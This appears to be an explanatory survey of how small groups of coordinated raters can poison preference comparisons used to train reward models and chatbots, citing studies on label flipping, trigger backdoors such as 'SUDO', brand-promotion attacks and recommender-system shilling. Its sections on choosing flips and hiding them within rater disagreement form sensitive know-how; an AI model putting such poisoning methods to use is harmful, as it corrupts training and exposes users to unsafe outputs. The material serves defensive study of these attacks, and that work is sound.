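# Sparse poisoning of crowdsourced preference comparisons, and whether displayed popularity concentrates the damage on unsafe outputs

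## What are preference comparisons, and what does it mean to poison them?

Many chatbots and image generators learn partly from preference comparisons, which are records of people choosing between two outputs. These people may be contractors, anonymous crowdworkers or ordinary users. Preference poisoning is the deliberate corruption of these judgements. For example, a small group of people can agree to submit false choices to try to change what the system produces for everyone.

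In recommender systems, which rank products or films by past ratings, a few fake ratings can do outsized harm because later users follow what already looks popular. It is not known whether the same thing could happen to preference data, or whether the damage would then concentrate on unsafe outputs. No published study appears to have tested both steps together.

### From a rater's click to a trained assistant

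A preference comparison is a record of a prompt, the reply a rater chose and the reply the rater rejected. For example, a prompt might ask what happens when two household cleaners mix. A language model gives two replies, one warning that the mixture gives off a toxic gas and the other explaining how to make more of it. The rater picks the warning, and the developer stores it as the chosen reply and the other as the rejected one.

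The best-known account of what happens next is OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). OpenAI used a screening test to choose about 40 contractors. To save time, the contractors ranked four to nine replies per prompt, and a ranking of nine contains 36 comparisons. OpenAI then trained a reward model on these comparisons. A reward model is a language model with its output layer replaced so that it returns a single number for a prompt and a reply. Training raises that number for the kinds of reply that people prefer.

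In the last step, the assistant writes replies to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the assistant towards higher scores. A penalty keeps the assistant from drifting too far from where it started. No person judges the replies in this step, so a fault in the reward model affects the assistant's training thousands of times. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

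RLHF is now one of several components of the training that follows a model's initial training on internet text (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). In another component, a program checks whether a maths answer or a piece of code is correct, and the result determines the reward. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that this kind of training uses no outside preference labels, so there are none to corrupt. Preference data remain important where a program can't check the output, which is often true when judging the safety of an open-ended reply.

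### The formula and the loss

To turn choices into scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. Write r_A and r_B for the scores of two replies to the same prompt. The model assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Equivalently, the log-odds of preferring A, ln(P / (1 − P)), equal r_A − r_B. Only the gap between the scores matters, so adding ten to both does not change P. A and B are equally likely to be chosen when the gap is zero, and A is chosen about 90% of the time when it is 2.2.

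Training then looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. For each comparison the developer computes

loss = −ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z),

and adjusts the reward model to make the average loss as small as possible. If the model already puts the chosen reply 2.2 ahead, the loss is about 0.11. If it puts the chosen reply 2.2 behind, the loss is about 2.3.

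An attacker exploits the slope of this curve. At a gap of 2.2, a comparison that agrees with the model widens the gap with a force of 0.1, and one that contradicts it narrows the gap with a force of 0.9, so one dissenting choice offsets nine that agree. This imbalance is how the model settles on 90% when 90% of people agree, but it also gives a dissenting choice bought by an attacker the same force as a sincere one.

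Two popular methods skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), applies the same loss to the pairs but replaces each reply's score with a measure of how much more likely the assistant is to write that reply than it was before training. KTO, introduced in *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024), doesn't need pairs and learns from single replies marked as desirable or undesirable, much like a thumbs up or down. Both methods are still exposed to false labels, because the assistant still learns from the labels.

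### Who the attacker is

The attacker here is a group of coordinated raters who control a small share of the labels, called the poisoning rate. They cannot change the training code or other people's choices. In *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) write that attackers can sign up on a crowdwork platform, get hired through an outsourcing firm, bribe existing raters, or infect raters' devices with malware. Each method takes resources, so Wu and colleagues limit the attacker to a fixed number of labels. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) also set a limit in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*. They stress that an attack differs from ordinary annotation noise because the attacker's false choices all push the same way, whereas careless mistakes partly cancel out.

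The attacker can corrupt the data by flipping labels or by adding comparisons. A flip reverses the verdict on a pair that was going into the dataset anyway. It removes one pull in the honest direction and adds one in the false direction, which shifts the total by the sum of the two pulls. That sum is 1 at any gap; at a gap of 2.2, for example, it is 0.1 + 0.9. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proves a general version of this for a simplified form of DPO: a flip shifts the training signal by a fixed amount, whatever the model has learned so far. That amount depends on how different the two replies are, so an attacker gains little by flipping a choice between near-duplicates.

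Adding comparisons leaves the honest records in place. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) added comparisons in which replies written to praise or disparage a chosen name, such as Coca Cola, were labelled as preferred to replies that real people had rejected. Whether an attacker is flipping or adding depends on how the developer collects data. A contractor who receives a fixed queue of pairs and answers some falsely is in effect flipping, because an honest contractor would have answered the same queue. A user who casts extra votes on an open website is adding, and often has no control over the text either. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) overcame this limit by asking the model to pick at random between a true and a false statement, and upvoting the false one whenever it came up.

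Attackers may also aim either to promote a target output above its rivals or to demote it below them. Within a single pair, promoting one reply demotes the other by the same amount. But across a dataset, a promoter looks to corrupt comparisons that outputs like the target lost, while a demoter looks for ones they won. Promotion could teach an assistant to answer dangerous requests, and demotion could bury accurate information, such as vaccine advice, an example given by Wu and colleagues.

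Some attacks work only when a secret phrase appears. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, imagined a rater who writes harmful requests, ends each with a trigger word such as "SUDO", and marks the more harmful reply as the better one. The aim is an assistant that behaves safely until somebody types the word. Baumgärtner and colleagues' attack needs no trigger and is meant to show up in ordinary use. Voters can make harmful outputs popular only under this second kind of attack, because they will hardly ever type a secret word and so will not see the outputs it unlocks.

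### Why no answer key exposes a false choice

A wrong preference label is harder to identify than a mislabelled photograph of a cat. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that preference data are not ground truth, because two reasonable raters may disagree and a rater may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. The preferred reply also need not be correct or even good, because the rater only has to judge it better than the alternative shown.

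Honest annotators disagree often enough that false answers can go unnoticed. OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, give or take 1.5 points. If one of them answered falsely on 2% of pairs and honestly on the rest, their expected agreement with colleagues would fall to about 71.7%, which is within the margin of error. Wu and colleagues conclude that even manual screening cannot reliably identify poisoned labels, since any of them might be a sincere but unusual opinion.

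That conclusion is strongest for matters of taste. Where a developer has written safety rules, a reviewer can check a choice against them, and a vote for the gas recipe looks bad under most rules. But the rules vary. When a user asked for something potentially harmful, OpenAI's contractors put helpfulness first while producing training data, and put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation, so an honest vote in one stage could violate the rules in the other. A reviewer also has to look at the pair to catch a bad vote. In the Anthropic dataset that Rando and Tramèr used, the same person wrote the prompt and ranked the two replies, so no record included a second opinion.

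### A worked example

An example shows why the number of honest judgements matters. Suppose 20 people judge the pair of replies about cleaners, and 18 choose the warning. If the reward model could fit this pair on its own, the loss would be smallest when the predicted preference matched the vote, at a reward gap of ln(18/2) = 2.20. If attackers flipped 8 of the 18 votes, the vote would be tied at 10 to 10. The gap would fall to ln(10/10) = 0, and the model would score the two replies equally. With a ninth flip, it would score the dangerous reply higher.

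Suppose only three people judge another pair, and all of them prefer the safe reply. Before the attack, this pair looks more one-sided than the first. A unanimous vote has no finite best gap, because the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. But with only three votes, two flips turn 3–0 into 1–2. The gap becomes ln(1/2) = −0.69, and the model now gives the dangerous reply a two-in-three chance of being chosen.

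| | 20 judgements, 18 safe | 3 judgements, 3 safe |
|---|---|---|
| Gap before the attack | 2.20 | no finite value |
| Flips | 8, to reach a tie | 2, to reverse the verdict |
| Gap after the flips | 0 | −0.69 |
| Added votes for the same result | 16 | 4 |
| Flips as a share of 30,000 comparisons | 0.027% | 0.007% |

The safety dataset that Wu and colleagues attacked has roughly thirty thousand comparisons, and either set of flips would be under 0.03% of it. An attacker who adds votes needs twice as many as one who flips them, because an added vote moves the margin by one and a flip moves it by two. The two pairs differ in coverage, meaning the number of honest judgements of an output or others like it.

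The example ignores how a neural reward model generalises between similar outputs, which is a large omission. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts two uses of the formula. Public chatbot arenas use it to rank whole models, and the arena described in the paper had more than 1.7 million comparisons across 130 models. In reward modelling, a given reply usually appears in only one comparison. The reward model can still score it because it computes each score from a numerical summary of the text, so replies with similar summaries get similar scores. Two flips may therefore have less effect than the table suggests if honest verdicts on similar replies offset them. They may have more effect if they also change the scores of many similar replies that nobody else has judged. The percentages do not predict what share of labels an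 attacker would need to corrupt a real reward model, and the most efficient attack by Wu and colleagues used 0.3% of the labels, more than ten times the larger figure.

### Two questions

One question is whether a few false comparisons can do real damage to a reward model, which would take only corrupted labels. Another is whether displayed popularity, meaning a score, count or rank that people see before they vote, increases that damage or steers it towards particular outputs. For that to happen, later voters must also be able to see the results of earlier votes, and many paid raters cannot.

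Popularity could act in three ways. One is the exposure effect, where popularity changes which outputs people judge at all, as when a site lists its top-rated images first and visitors never scroll to the rest.

The judgement effect changes the rater's verdict, as when a rater who sees a high score leans towards the output that carries it. There is some indirect evidence for this effect. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) showed people pairs of short routes through a simple driving game, and found that displaying calculated scores brought their choices closer to the rule behind the scores. Those scores measured how well the vehicle had done, not what other people thought of it.

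In the retraining effect, a developer trains a model on the votes, the new model produces more of whatever voters favored, and users then vote on those outputs.

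## How few false comparisons does it take to distort a reward model?

Wu and colleagues had to flip only 0.3% of the labels in a safety dataset, about 90 of them, to make a reward model give its top score to the reply it would otherwise have scored lowest. Other attacks required between 1% and 5% of the data, and some failed even at 5%. Much of that variation depends on what the attacker wanted and on whether the researchers tested the reward model or the assistant trained with it.

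### The attacker's problem

Wu and colleagues give the attacker a target output, c, and a budget of B flips. The attacker wants the reward model to score c above as many rivals as possible, and so looks for the flips that maximise

P(R_θ(c) ≥ R_θ(x)).

Here x is a rival drawn at random, R_θ is the reward model's score, and θ is the model's parameters after the developer trains it on the altered data. An attacker who wants to lower c's ranking minimises the same quantity.

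θ depends on the flips through an entire training run, so the attacker faces one optimisation problem nested inside another. Brute force is infeasible because there are more than 10^264 ways to pick 90 labels out of 30,000, and the attacker would have to train a new reward model to test each one. The attacker also can't know which outputs the target will be compared with later. Wu and colleagues use outputs already in the dataset as stand-ins. They justify this by proving that the number of stand-ins needed for a given precision grows only polynomially with the complexity of the reward model.

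They tried two ways of choosing the flips. The gradient attack turns the problem into a smooth one. It replaces the number of beaten rivals with the target's score minus the average score, and it temporarily allows a label to be partly flipped. Write δ for the changes to the labels, L for the training loss and H for the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. A standard result in calculus then gives the effect of a small label change on the trained parameters:

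dθ/dδ = −H⁻¹ · d(∇L)/dδ.

The attacker follows this slope from several random starting points, averages the results, and flips the B labels with the largest values. Averaging matters because the attacker doesn't know the random numbers the developer will start training with. An older version of the method without averaging had almost no success on the simulated robots described below.

The gradient attack is hard to scale because H has an entry for every pair of parameters, or about 5 × 10^19 entries for a model with seven billion parameters. Wu and colleagues therefore ran it only on much smaller models.

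The other method, rank-by-distance, is much cruder. It flips the comparisons in which the losing output (or, for a demotion, the winning one) most resembles the target, and relies on the reward model to generalize from these to the target. Resemblance can mean similar text, similar internal representations or similar scores. It often did as well as the gradient attack, and on one dataset of product reviews it did much better. This is a problem for developers because a rater could apply a rough version of the method by eye.

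### What 90 flips did

For the safety test, Wu and colleagues used PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, a public dataset in which annotators marked the less harmful of two replies. They trained a reward model on it, starting from the language model LLaMA-7B. To make the attacks as hard as possible, they had the attacker promote the reply that an honestly trained reward model scored lowest, or demote the one it scored highest. Flipping 0.3% of the labels with the crude method made both attacks succeed 100% of the time.

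Accuracy on ordinary test comparisons hardly changed, so a developer who checked only that number would not have noticed the attack. The defences that the team tried on this dataset made no real difference. The steady accuracy also shows that the damage was narrow, because the reward model still ranked most other pairs as before. The attacker had changed the score of one reply, and presumably of others like it, but had not taught the model to prefer harmful replies in general.

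There are two more reasons for caution. Wu and colleagues ran the safety experiment only once, because it required so much computing, and all the others five times. The 0.3% figure also applies only to the reward model. When they then trained an assistant, they used higher poisoning rates and an easier target, a randomly chosen reply that an assistant trained on honest data picked less than 1% of the time. The poisoned assistant picked it 93% of the time when 1% of the labels were false, 93.5% at 3% and 99% at 5%. So about 300 flips were enough to make the assistant usually pick the target reply, but it is unknown whether 90 would have been enough.

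### Why the safety data gave way so easily

The same attacks were less successful against reward models that Wu and colleagues trained on Amazon product reviews and on short recordings of simulated robots, where the simulator's score determined which recording was better. The table shows how often the best attack promoted its target. The numbers of flips are calculated from the sizes of the training sets.

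| Data | Training comparisons | Share flipped | Number flipped | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety replies | about 30,000 | 0.3% | about 90 | 100% |
| Amazon reviews | 4,500 | 1% | 45 | 60–70% |
| Amazon reviews | 4,500 | 5% | 225 | 100% |
| Hopper (a one-legged robot) | 1,250 | 5% | about 63 | over 60% |
| Hopper | 1,250 | 10% | 125 | about 90% |
| Reacher and Walker (two other robots) | 1,250 | 10% | 125 | just over 50% |

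Atari games, where the reward model took images as input, were generally even harder to attack than the robots. The best attack on them reached nearly 50% with 5% of the labels.

Wu and colleagues attribute the weakness of the safety data to repetition. The dataset covers a fairly small set of prompts and replies, and many of the replies are identical or nearly so. A typical target therefore has many similar replies spread across many comparisons, and flipping any of those comparisons pushes the target's score in the same direction.

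There is some mathematics behind this. In their work on efficient label flipping, Yang and colleagues derive a limit on how far K flips can push a model. Suppose a single flip can shift the training signal by at most b, and let μ be the greatest similarity between the directions of any two flips, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Then K flips can shift the signal by at most

b · √(K + μK(K − 1)).

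If the flips are unrelated, μ is 0 and the limit is b√K, so an attacker needs at least 100 flips to push ten times as far as a single flip. If they all point the same way, μ is 1 and the limit is bK, so 10 near-duplicates might be enough. The proof covers a simplified form of DPO in which the policy depends on a fixed list of features, so it can't predict the numbers for LLaMA-7B, but it does explain why a dataset full of near-copies would be easier to poison than a varied one of the same size.

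Repetition may not be the whole explanation, though. The safety data look more than thirty times as fragile as Hopper when the flips are counted as a percentage of labels, but the actual numbers of flips are close, at about 90 for the safety data and 125 for Hopper. The robot datasets were small, so each flip made up a larger share of the labels. The attack that needed the fewest flips in the whole study demoted the best Hopper recording, and it worked almost every time with 1% of the labels flipped, or about a dozen.

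### How much reaches the assistant

A distorted reward model does no harm until somebody uses it to train an assistant or filter its outputs. Several other teams have studied the effects on the assistant, and they chose quite different goals.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *RLHFPoison*, tried to make an assistant long-winded, which costs money where providers charge by length. Their attack, RankPoison, flips labels in favour of longer replies but avoids flips that would noticeably weaken the model's safety. Baumgärtner and colleagues wanted the assistant to praise or disparage a chosen name. Rando and Tramèr wanted it to obey harmful requests that contain a secret trigger. Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonBench*, compared 21 language models under similar trigger attacks.

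| Attack | False data | Effect on the reward model | Effect on the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues: promote one reply | 0.3–5% of labels flipped | Target beats its rivals 100% of the time at 0.3% | Picks a random target 93% of the time at 1% |
| Wang and colleagues: longer answers | 5% of labels flipped | Scores the longer reply higher in 50% of pairs, up from 42% | Longer answers on 73% of prompts |
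| Baumgärtner and colleagues: praise or disparage a name | 1% or 4.6% added, plus false fine-tuning examples | Prefers the planted reply to the one people chose in 80–95% of pairs | 18 of 24 attacks succeed |
| Rando and Tramèr: obey harmful requests with a trigger | 0.5–10% of comparisons altered | With the trigger, picks the safer reply 43% of the time at 0.5%, down from 73% | Little change until about 5% |
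| Fu and colleagues: mention a name after a trigger | 3% of comparisons altered | None (DPO has no separate reward model) | Average success from under 1% to 82%, depending on the model |

Rando and Tramèr report the sharpest loss in reward model accuracy. With only 212 false comparisons, they made the reward model usually score the more harmful reply higher when the trigger was present. Changing the assistant's behavior took about ten times as many, roughly 2,100. At a 4% poisoning rate, the reward model was wrong about 70% of the time when the trigger was present, but the assistant still behaved safely. They concluded that RLHF is surprisingly robust to this kind of attack, and that a 5% rate might be impractical for a real attacker.

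The threshold depended on the setup. An attack at 3% worked when reinforcement learning made two passes over the data instead of one. It also worked when the attacker poisoned only conversations about a single topic, although the assistant then gave harmful answers mostly on that topic. But when the target was the reward model, poisoning the most harmful conversations worked no better than poisoning random ones.

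RankPoison's effect weakened much less between the reward model and the assistant. The reward model moved by only about nine percentage points, yet the average answer grew from 63 tokens to 86 (a token is a word or part of a word). The 73% figure shows a clear but not overwhelming effect, since 50% would mean no difference from the clean assistant. Flipping 5% at random among the pairs in which the longer reply had lost gave 57%.

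Wang and colleagues also tested a version of the attack that was supposed to work only on questions containing a common word. The poisoned assistant gave longer answers than the clean one on 70.15% of those questions and on 54.37% of the rest. On questions without the word, the reward model's preference for length barely changed, from 43.6% to 44.3% of pairs, but the assistant's answers still grew by about 14%. Someone who inspected only the reward model would have missed this effect.

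The flipped labels also made the assistant less safe, although they weren't meant to. A separate classifier flagged 7.4% of the clean assistant's answers as harmful, compared with 9.9% after RankPoison and 13.7% after the random flips. The labels in this dataset recorded which reply was less harmful, so flipping them for any reason removed some of the safety training. An attacker who only wants to promote a product might therefore also make the assistant less safe.

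Baumgärtner and colleagues report what looks like the most dramatic result in the table, but it has to be compared with how often a clean reward model already preferred the planted replies. On HH-RLHF, a set of conversations with an assistant, a clean model preferred them in only 14–31% of pairs, so the attack changed a great deal. On SHP, which draws its preferences from votes on Reddit, a clean model already preferred them in 62–67% of pairs, apparently because a language model had written them and the reward model scored that style highly. The attack on SHP added about 20 to 30 percentage points.

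The effect on the assistant depended heavily on whether the attack aimed to have the name praised or criticised. In each of three training rounds, Baumgärtner and colleagues had the assistant write 32 replies to each prompt and fine-tuned it on the highest-scoring reply. After 10 of the 12 attacks aimed at praise, the name appeared favourably in at least 95% of answers, including answers to unrelated questions. None of the attacks aimed at criticism reached 95%, and after five of them the name appeared unfavourably in 3% of answers or fewer.

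### Reinforcement learning needs something to reward

One explanation for these differences is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour the assistant already shows occasionally. Every assistant's answers vary in length, so even a small bias towards longer answers can affect training. But a well-behaved assistant rarely writes instructions for a crime, so training has few such answers to reinforce, even if the reward model favours them.

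Baumgärtner and colleagues found thresholds that fit this account. Every attack succeeded if the assistant mentioned the name in the desired way more than 5.3% of the time before reinforcement learning. With one exception, attacks succeeded only when the reward model preferred the planted reply in at least 82.8% of pairs. They infer that an attacker who can corrupt only the reward model will probably fail unless the assistant already mentions the name in the desired way fairly often.

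Wu and colleagues' result fits this explanation poorly. Their clean assistant picked the target less than 1% of the time, and they raised that to 93% without changing its earlier training. They report only three numbers for a single target, which is too little evidence to determine why.

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* provides the strongest support. It tested attacks on several stages of training at once, using Llama-3 and Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters. Assistants usually go through supervised fine-tuning, where they imitate written examples of good replies, before they learn from preferences. In this experiment, the fine-tuning data included 4,500 refusals, and corrupting 90 of them (2%) made the model obey more than 90% of harmful requests that contained a trigger.

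Honest preference training then removed almost all of the effect. In the reverse experiment, with clean fine-tuning data, poisoning 5% of the reward model's comparisons had no meaningful effect on the finished assistant either. But when the attacker poisoned both datasets, the attack worked. The fine-tuning examples trained the assistant to misbehave, and the corrupted reward model kept the honest feedback from correcting it. A developer who tested each dataset separately would have judged both harmless, a mistake the paper calls the single-attacker illusion.

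DPO offered less protection. On the smallest Qwen3 model, 2% of false comparisons were enough for 100% success without any poisoning of the earlier stage. When 0.5% of the refusals were also corrupted, 1% or less was enough. These percentages apply to datasets of different sizes. Half a percent of 4,500 refusals is about 22 examples, while half a percent of the preference data used by Rando and Tramèr, who worked with the same public collection, is 212. About 22 corrupted refusals therefore replaced several hundred false comparisons.

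This makes Rando and Tramèr's 5% threshold harder to interpret. In their main experiments, they also put the poisoned conversations in the fine-tuning data. They write that the attack works without this, but in the 2026 experiments, poisoning only the reward model's training data at 5% had no effect. The newer models had also been trained on thousands of explicit refusals, which would leave fewer harmful replies for a corrupted reward model to reward. On present evidence, 5% is a reasonable guess for a trigger attack that also poisons the fine-tuning data, but probably too low for one that doesn't.

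Poisoned written examples are generally more powerful than false comparisons, because the attacker writes the exact answer the model is to learn, while a rater can usually only choose between two answers written by the model or someone else. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) hid triggers in data that developers might use to raise their models' test scores. After fine-tuning on these data, the attacks had success rates of 82–100% in all 30 experiments, at poisoning rates of 2–10%.

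### Does the share matter, or the number?

A poisoning rate of 1% means 300 false comparisons in a dataset of 30,000 and 10,000 in a dataset of a million. Large developers are fairly safe from small groups if the damage depends on the share of false comparisons, but not if a fixed number is enough.

Rando and Tramèr lean towards the view that the share of false comparisons matters more than their number. In their experiments, two passes over data with 3% poison produced a weaker backdoor than one pass over data with 5%, even though the two passes exposed the model to poisoned prompts more often (about 2,550 times, against 2,130). This shows that repeating false examples helps the attacker less than adding new ones. It doesn't show whether share or number matters more, because the dataset stayed the same size and the two rose together. Separating them would take an experiment that added honest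 comparisons while holding the number of false ones fixed, and none of these studies ran one.

Fu and colleagues varied the share more finely, from 0.01% to 5%, and found that the logarithm of the attack's effect rose in a straight line. For Llama-3 8B and one company's name, the fitted line is

ln f = 143.37r − 7.41,

where f is how often the name appears and r is the share of poisoned data. Each extra percentage point multiplies f by about 4.2. The line puts f at 0.06% with no poison, 0.07% with 0.1% poison, 0.25% with 1%, 4.5% with 3% and 79% with 5%.

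For this model and this name, the formula suggests that an attacker achieves almost nothing at 0.1% poison and that most of the damage arrives between 3% and 5%. Fu and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion, that even a minimal amount of poison can change a model's behaviour substantially. The line fits some cases much better than others, and it must eventually break down because no name can appear in more than 100% of answers.

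The effect of a given share of poison is also hard to predict. With 3% poison, one attack on Llama-3 8B succeeded between 5% and 97% of the time, depending only on which trigger the attacker picked. Llama-2 7B took up one name in 4% of cases and another in 96%. Bigger models were not reliably safer. In the Qwen-2.5 family, average success rose from 8% for the smallest model to 78% for the largest, while in the Yi-1.5 family it fell from 2.3% to 0.7%. No model in any of the experiments described here had more than about 14 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the largest commercial systems.

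Theory offers a clearer answer, at least for simple models. Yang and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by Nika and colleagues, which shows that an attacker who adds false comparisons needs a number that grows in proportion to the original dataset. For flips, Yang and colleagues prove a minimum of their own:

number of flips ≥ ‖g‖ / 2β.

Here β is a DPO setting that controls how strongly each comparison counts, and ‖g‖ measures how hard the honest data would pull the model back if it were already where the attacker wants it. This pull is a sum over all the comparisons, so doubling the dataset with more data of the same kind roughly doubles both the pull and the minimum number of flips. On this account, the minimum share of comparisons the attacker must flip stays about the same.

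But new data make the attack harder only if they are of the same kind. Suppose the attacker wants to change how the model judges questions about household chemicals, and the developer adds a million comparisons about poetry. If judging the poems draws on none of the same features, ‖g‖ stays the same and the attacker needs as many flips as before, although those flips are now a far smaller share of the dataset. The attacker has to outweigh the honest data that cover the target, and the share of the whole dataset is a good guide to that only when the honest data are spread evenly.

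This would reconcile much of the evidence. An attack on one reply, like Wu and colleagues', has to outweigh only the honest comparisons nearby, and flipping about 90 of 30,000 comparisons was enough. A trigger meant to unlock every kind of harmful answer has to work against safety training on all of them, and needed thousands of flips. Rando and Tramèr's attack on a single topic falls in between. This explanation is still an inference from experiments that differ in many other ways, and real reward models share features between topics much more than in the poetry example.

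The minimum from Yang and colleagues also doesn't show whether an attacker could find the right flips. Picking the smallest set that works is NP-hard, so no known method solves it quickly in every case. They offer two shortcuts, the faster of which repeatedly picks the comparison whose flip points most nearly in the desired direction. It took about a ten-thousandth of a second on a set of 50 comparisons drawn from SHP. Their tests on real data were tiny, though, and somewhat artificial. They flipped 7 labels out of 50, or 10 out of 401, worked out what model would result, and checked whether the method could recover the same flips, which it could under favourable conditions. Because the researchers chose the flips in advance, these tests evaluate the search method but don't show how few flips a real attacker would need.

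### Which comparisons can the attacker reach?

Almost all the low figures assume that the attacker can choose freely which labels to corrupt, which a hired rater cannot do. Wang and colleagues say they gave their attacker access to the whole dataset to explore the worst case.

Wu and colleagues point out that only 70 annotators produced the full PKU-SafeRLHF collection of about 330,000 question-and-answer pairs, and that four of them could have poisoned nearly 6% of it. That exceeds the 5% used by RankPoison. A single annotator with an equal share of the work would control 1.4%, over four times the rate in the 0.3% attack.

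An annotator who labels 1.4% of the comparisons would see few that resemble the target. If the developer assigns comparisons at random, one annotator receives about one in 70 of those that do. Of the 90 comparisons whose labels Wu and colleagues flipped, one dishonest annotator would have received one or two, and four would have received about five. They could also flip all their other labels, but most of those would have little to do with the target.

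Wu and colleagues tested attackers who knew, and could alter, only part of the data, and found that success fell rather slowly as that part shrank. But they ran those tests only on the robots and the Atari games, not on the safety data. A developer who assigns work in batches by topic would also make the attack easier, because one rater might then receive most of a neighbourhood.

By contrast, users of an open website add their own comparisons, so they can keep producing new ones close to the target, including on subjects that hardly anyone else has asked about.

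## How do a few fake raters distort a recommender system?

Dishonest raters were a problem for recommender systems long before chatbots were trained on preferences. In *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, Lam and Riedl (2004) added 100 fake users to a film database with 7,463 real ones. The 22 films that the fake users promoted went from filling less than one place in the average person's top 40 recommendations to filling more than eleven.

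This is a shilling attack, in which fake or paid raters promote or demote chosen items. The fake users gave top marks to the 22 films and rated everything else much as an ordinary user would. Those ordinary-looking ratings accounted for most of the attack's effect, because the system used them to determine whose opinions were relevant to whom.

### How collaborative filtering works

Collaborative filtering predicts what a person will like from other people's ratings, on the assumption that people who agreed in the past will agree again. To predict whether Alice will like a certain book, a user-based system looks at everyone who has rated that book and picks the people whose other ratings correlate best with hers. These people are her neighbours. The prediction is

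Alice's average + Σ w_v (r_v − m_v) / Σ w_v,

where r_v is neighbour v's rating of the book, m_v is that neighbour's average rating, and w_v is the correlation between the neighbour's ratings and Alice's. If all the neighbours rated the book one point above their own averages, the system predicts that Alice will rate it one point above hers.

An item-based system compares books instead of people. To predict Alice's rating of a book, it finds other books with similar rating patterns and uses the ratings she gave them.

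### Alice and Eve

*Identifying Attack Models for Secure Recommendation* (Burke, Mobasher and colleagues, 2005) illustrates an attack on a user-based system using the example of a small bookshop. Ratings run from 0 to 1. Eve wants the shop to recommend her book to Alice, so she creates five fake accounts. The table shows Alice, the three real users closest to her and the two most useful fakes.

| | Book 1 | Book 2 | Book 3 | Book 4 | Eve's book | Correlation with Alice |
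|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | ? | |
| User 3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.97 |
| User 4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | | 0.2 | 0.87 |
| User 2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.6 | | 0.2 | 0.33 |
| Fake 1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Fake 4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.97 |

Suppose the system predicts Alice's rating of Eve's book by copying her closest neighbour's rating. Before the fake raters are added, her closest neighbour is User 3, who hated the book, so the prediction is 0.0. Adding them makes Fake 1 her closest neighbour and raises the prediction to 1.0.

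Using more neighbours doesn't protect Alice. The three closest real users gave the book an average rating of 0.13. After the attack, the three closest accounts are Fake 1, Fake 4 and User 3, whose average rating is 0.67, so the shop still recommends the book. Eve has taken two of the three places in Alice's neighbourhood without altering anyone else's ratings or persuading anyone that her book is good.

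The example overstates the attacker's power, since Fake 1 has exactly the same tastes as Alice and Fake 4 is a copy of User 3. A real attacker can't normally see other people's ratings.

### What 100 fake users did

Lam and Riedl's attackers knew much less. In the random attack, each fake user rated non-target films at random, with the same overall average and spread as the real ratings. In the average attack, the fake user's rating for each film varied around that film's average, which many sites display. Before the attack, the target films filled an average of 0.57 places in a top-40 list on the user-based system and 0.24 on the item-based one. The places in the table below are calculated from the percentage changes the study reports.

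| System | Attack | Fake users | Rise in predicted rating (5-point scale) | Places in the top 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User-based | Random | 25 | 0.50 | 4.6 |
| User-based | Random | 100 | 0.83 | 10.0 |
| User-based | Average | 25 | 1.03 | 7.9 |
| User-based | Average | 100 | 1.30 | 11.5 |
| Item-based | Random | 100 | 0.07 | 0.8 |
| Item-based | Average | 100 | 0.47 | 0.5 |

In the average attack on the user-based system, the first 25 fake users caused most of the damage, and quadrupling their number added much less. In the random attack, quadrupling the number more than doubled the number of places that the target films filled. As with the poisoned reward models, overall accuracy was a poor indicator of the attack, since the average prediction error never rose by more than 0.023 points.

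These attacks were larger than the number of fake accounts suggests. A hundred accounts made up about 1.3% of the users, but each fake user rated all 3,404 films, while the average real user had rated about 134. The fake users therefore supplied roughly a quarter of all the ratings in the altered database, and even 25 of them supplied about 8%. Lam and Riedl acknowledge that an operator could easily spot accounts with so many ratings.

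Films with few ratings were the easiest to push into the user-based system's lists. In the largest average attack, a film's existing number of ratings explained 87% of the variation in how much it gained. One likely reason is that only people who have rated a film can serve as neighbours for it. The system used 20 neighbours, so a film with seven honest ratings left at least 13 places that only fakes could fill. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because the predicted ratings of obscure films didn't rise reliably more than those of popular ones. The item-based system's lists showed no such pattern.

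Lam and Riedl conclude that new items need the most protection, because they start with no ratings and are often the ones a seller most wants to promote. A MovieLens user who was convinced that people were shilling new films on the site partly prompted their study. They looked for evidence of this but found none.

### What the attacker has to know

Mobasher, Burke and colleagues report in *Effective Attack Models for Shilling Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Systems* (2005) that the average attack works against a user-based system with the average ratings of only a small subset of items, rather than every item. They also tested two attacks that need almost no data from the system.

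| Attack | How the fake profile rates other items | What the attacker must know | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | At random around the overall average | Overall average and spread | Works on user-based systems, but less well than the average attack |
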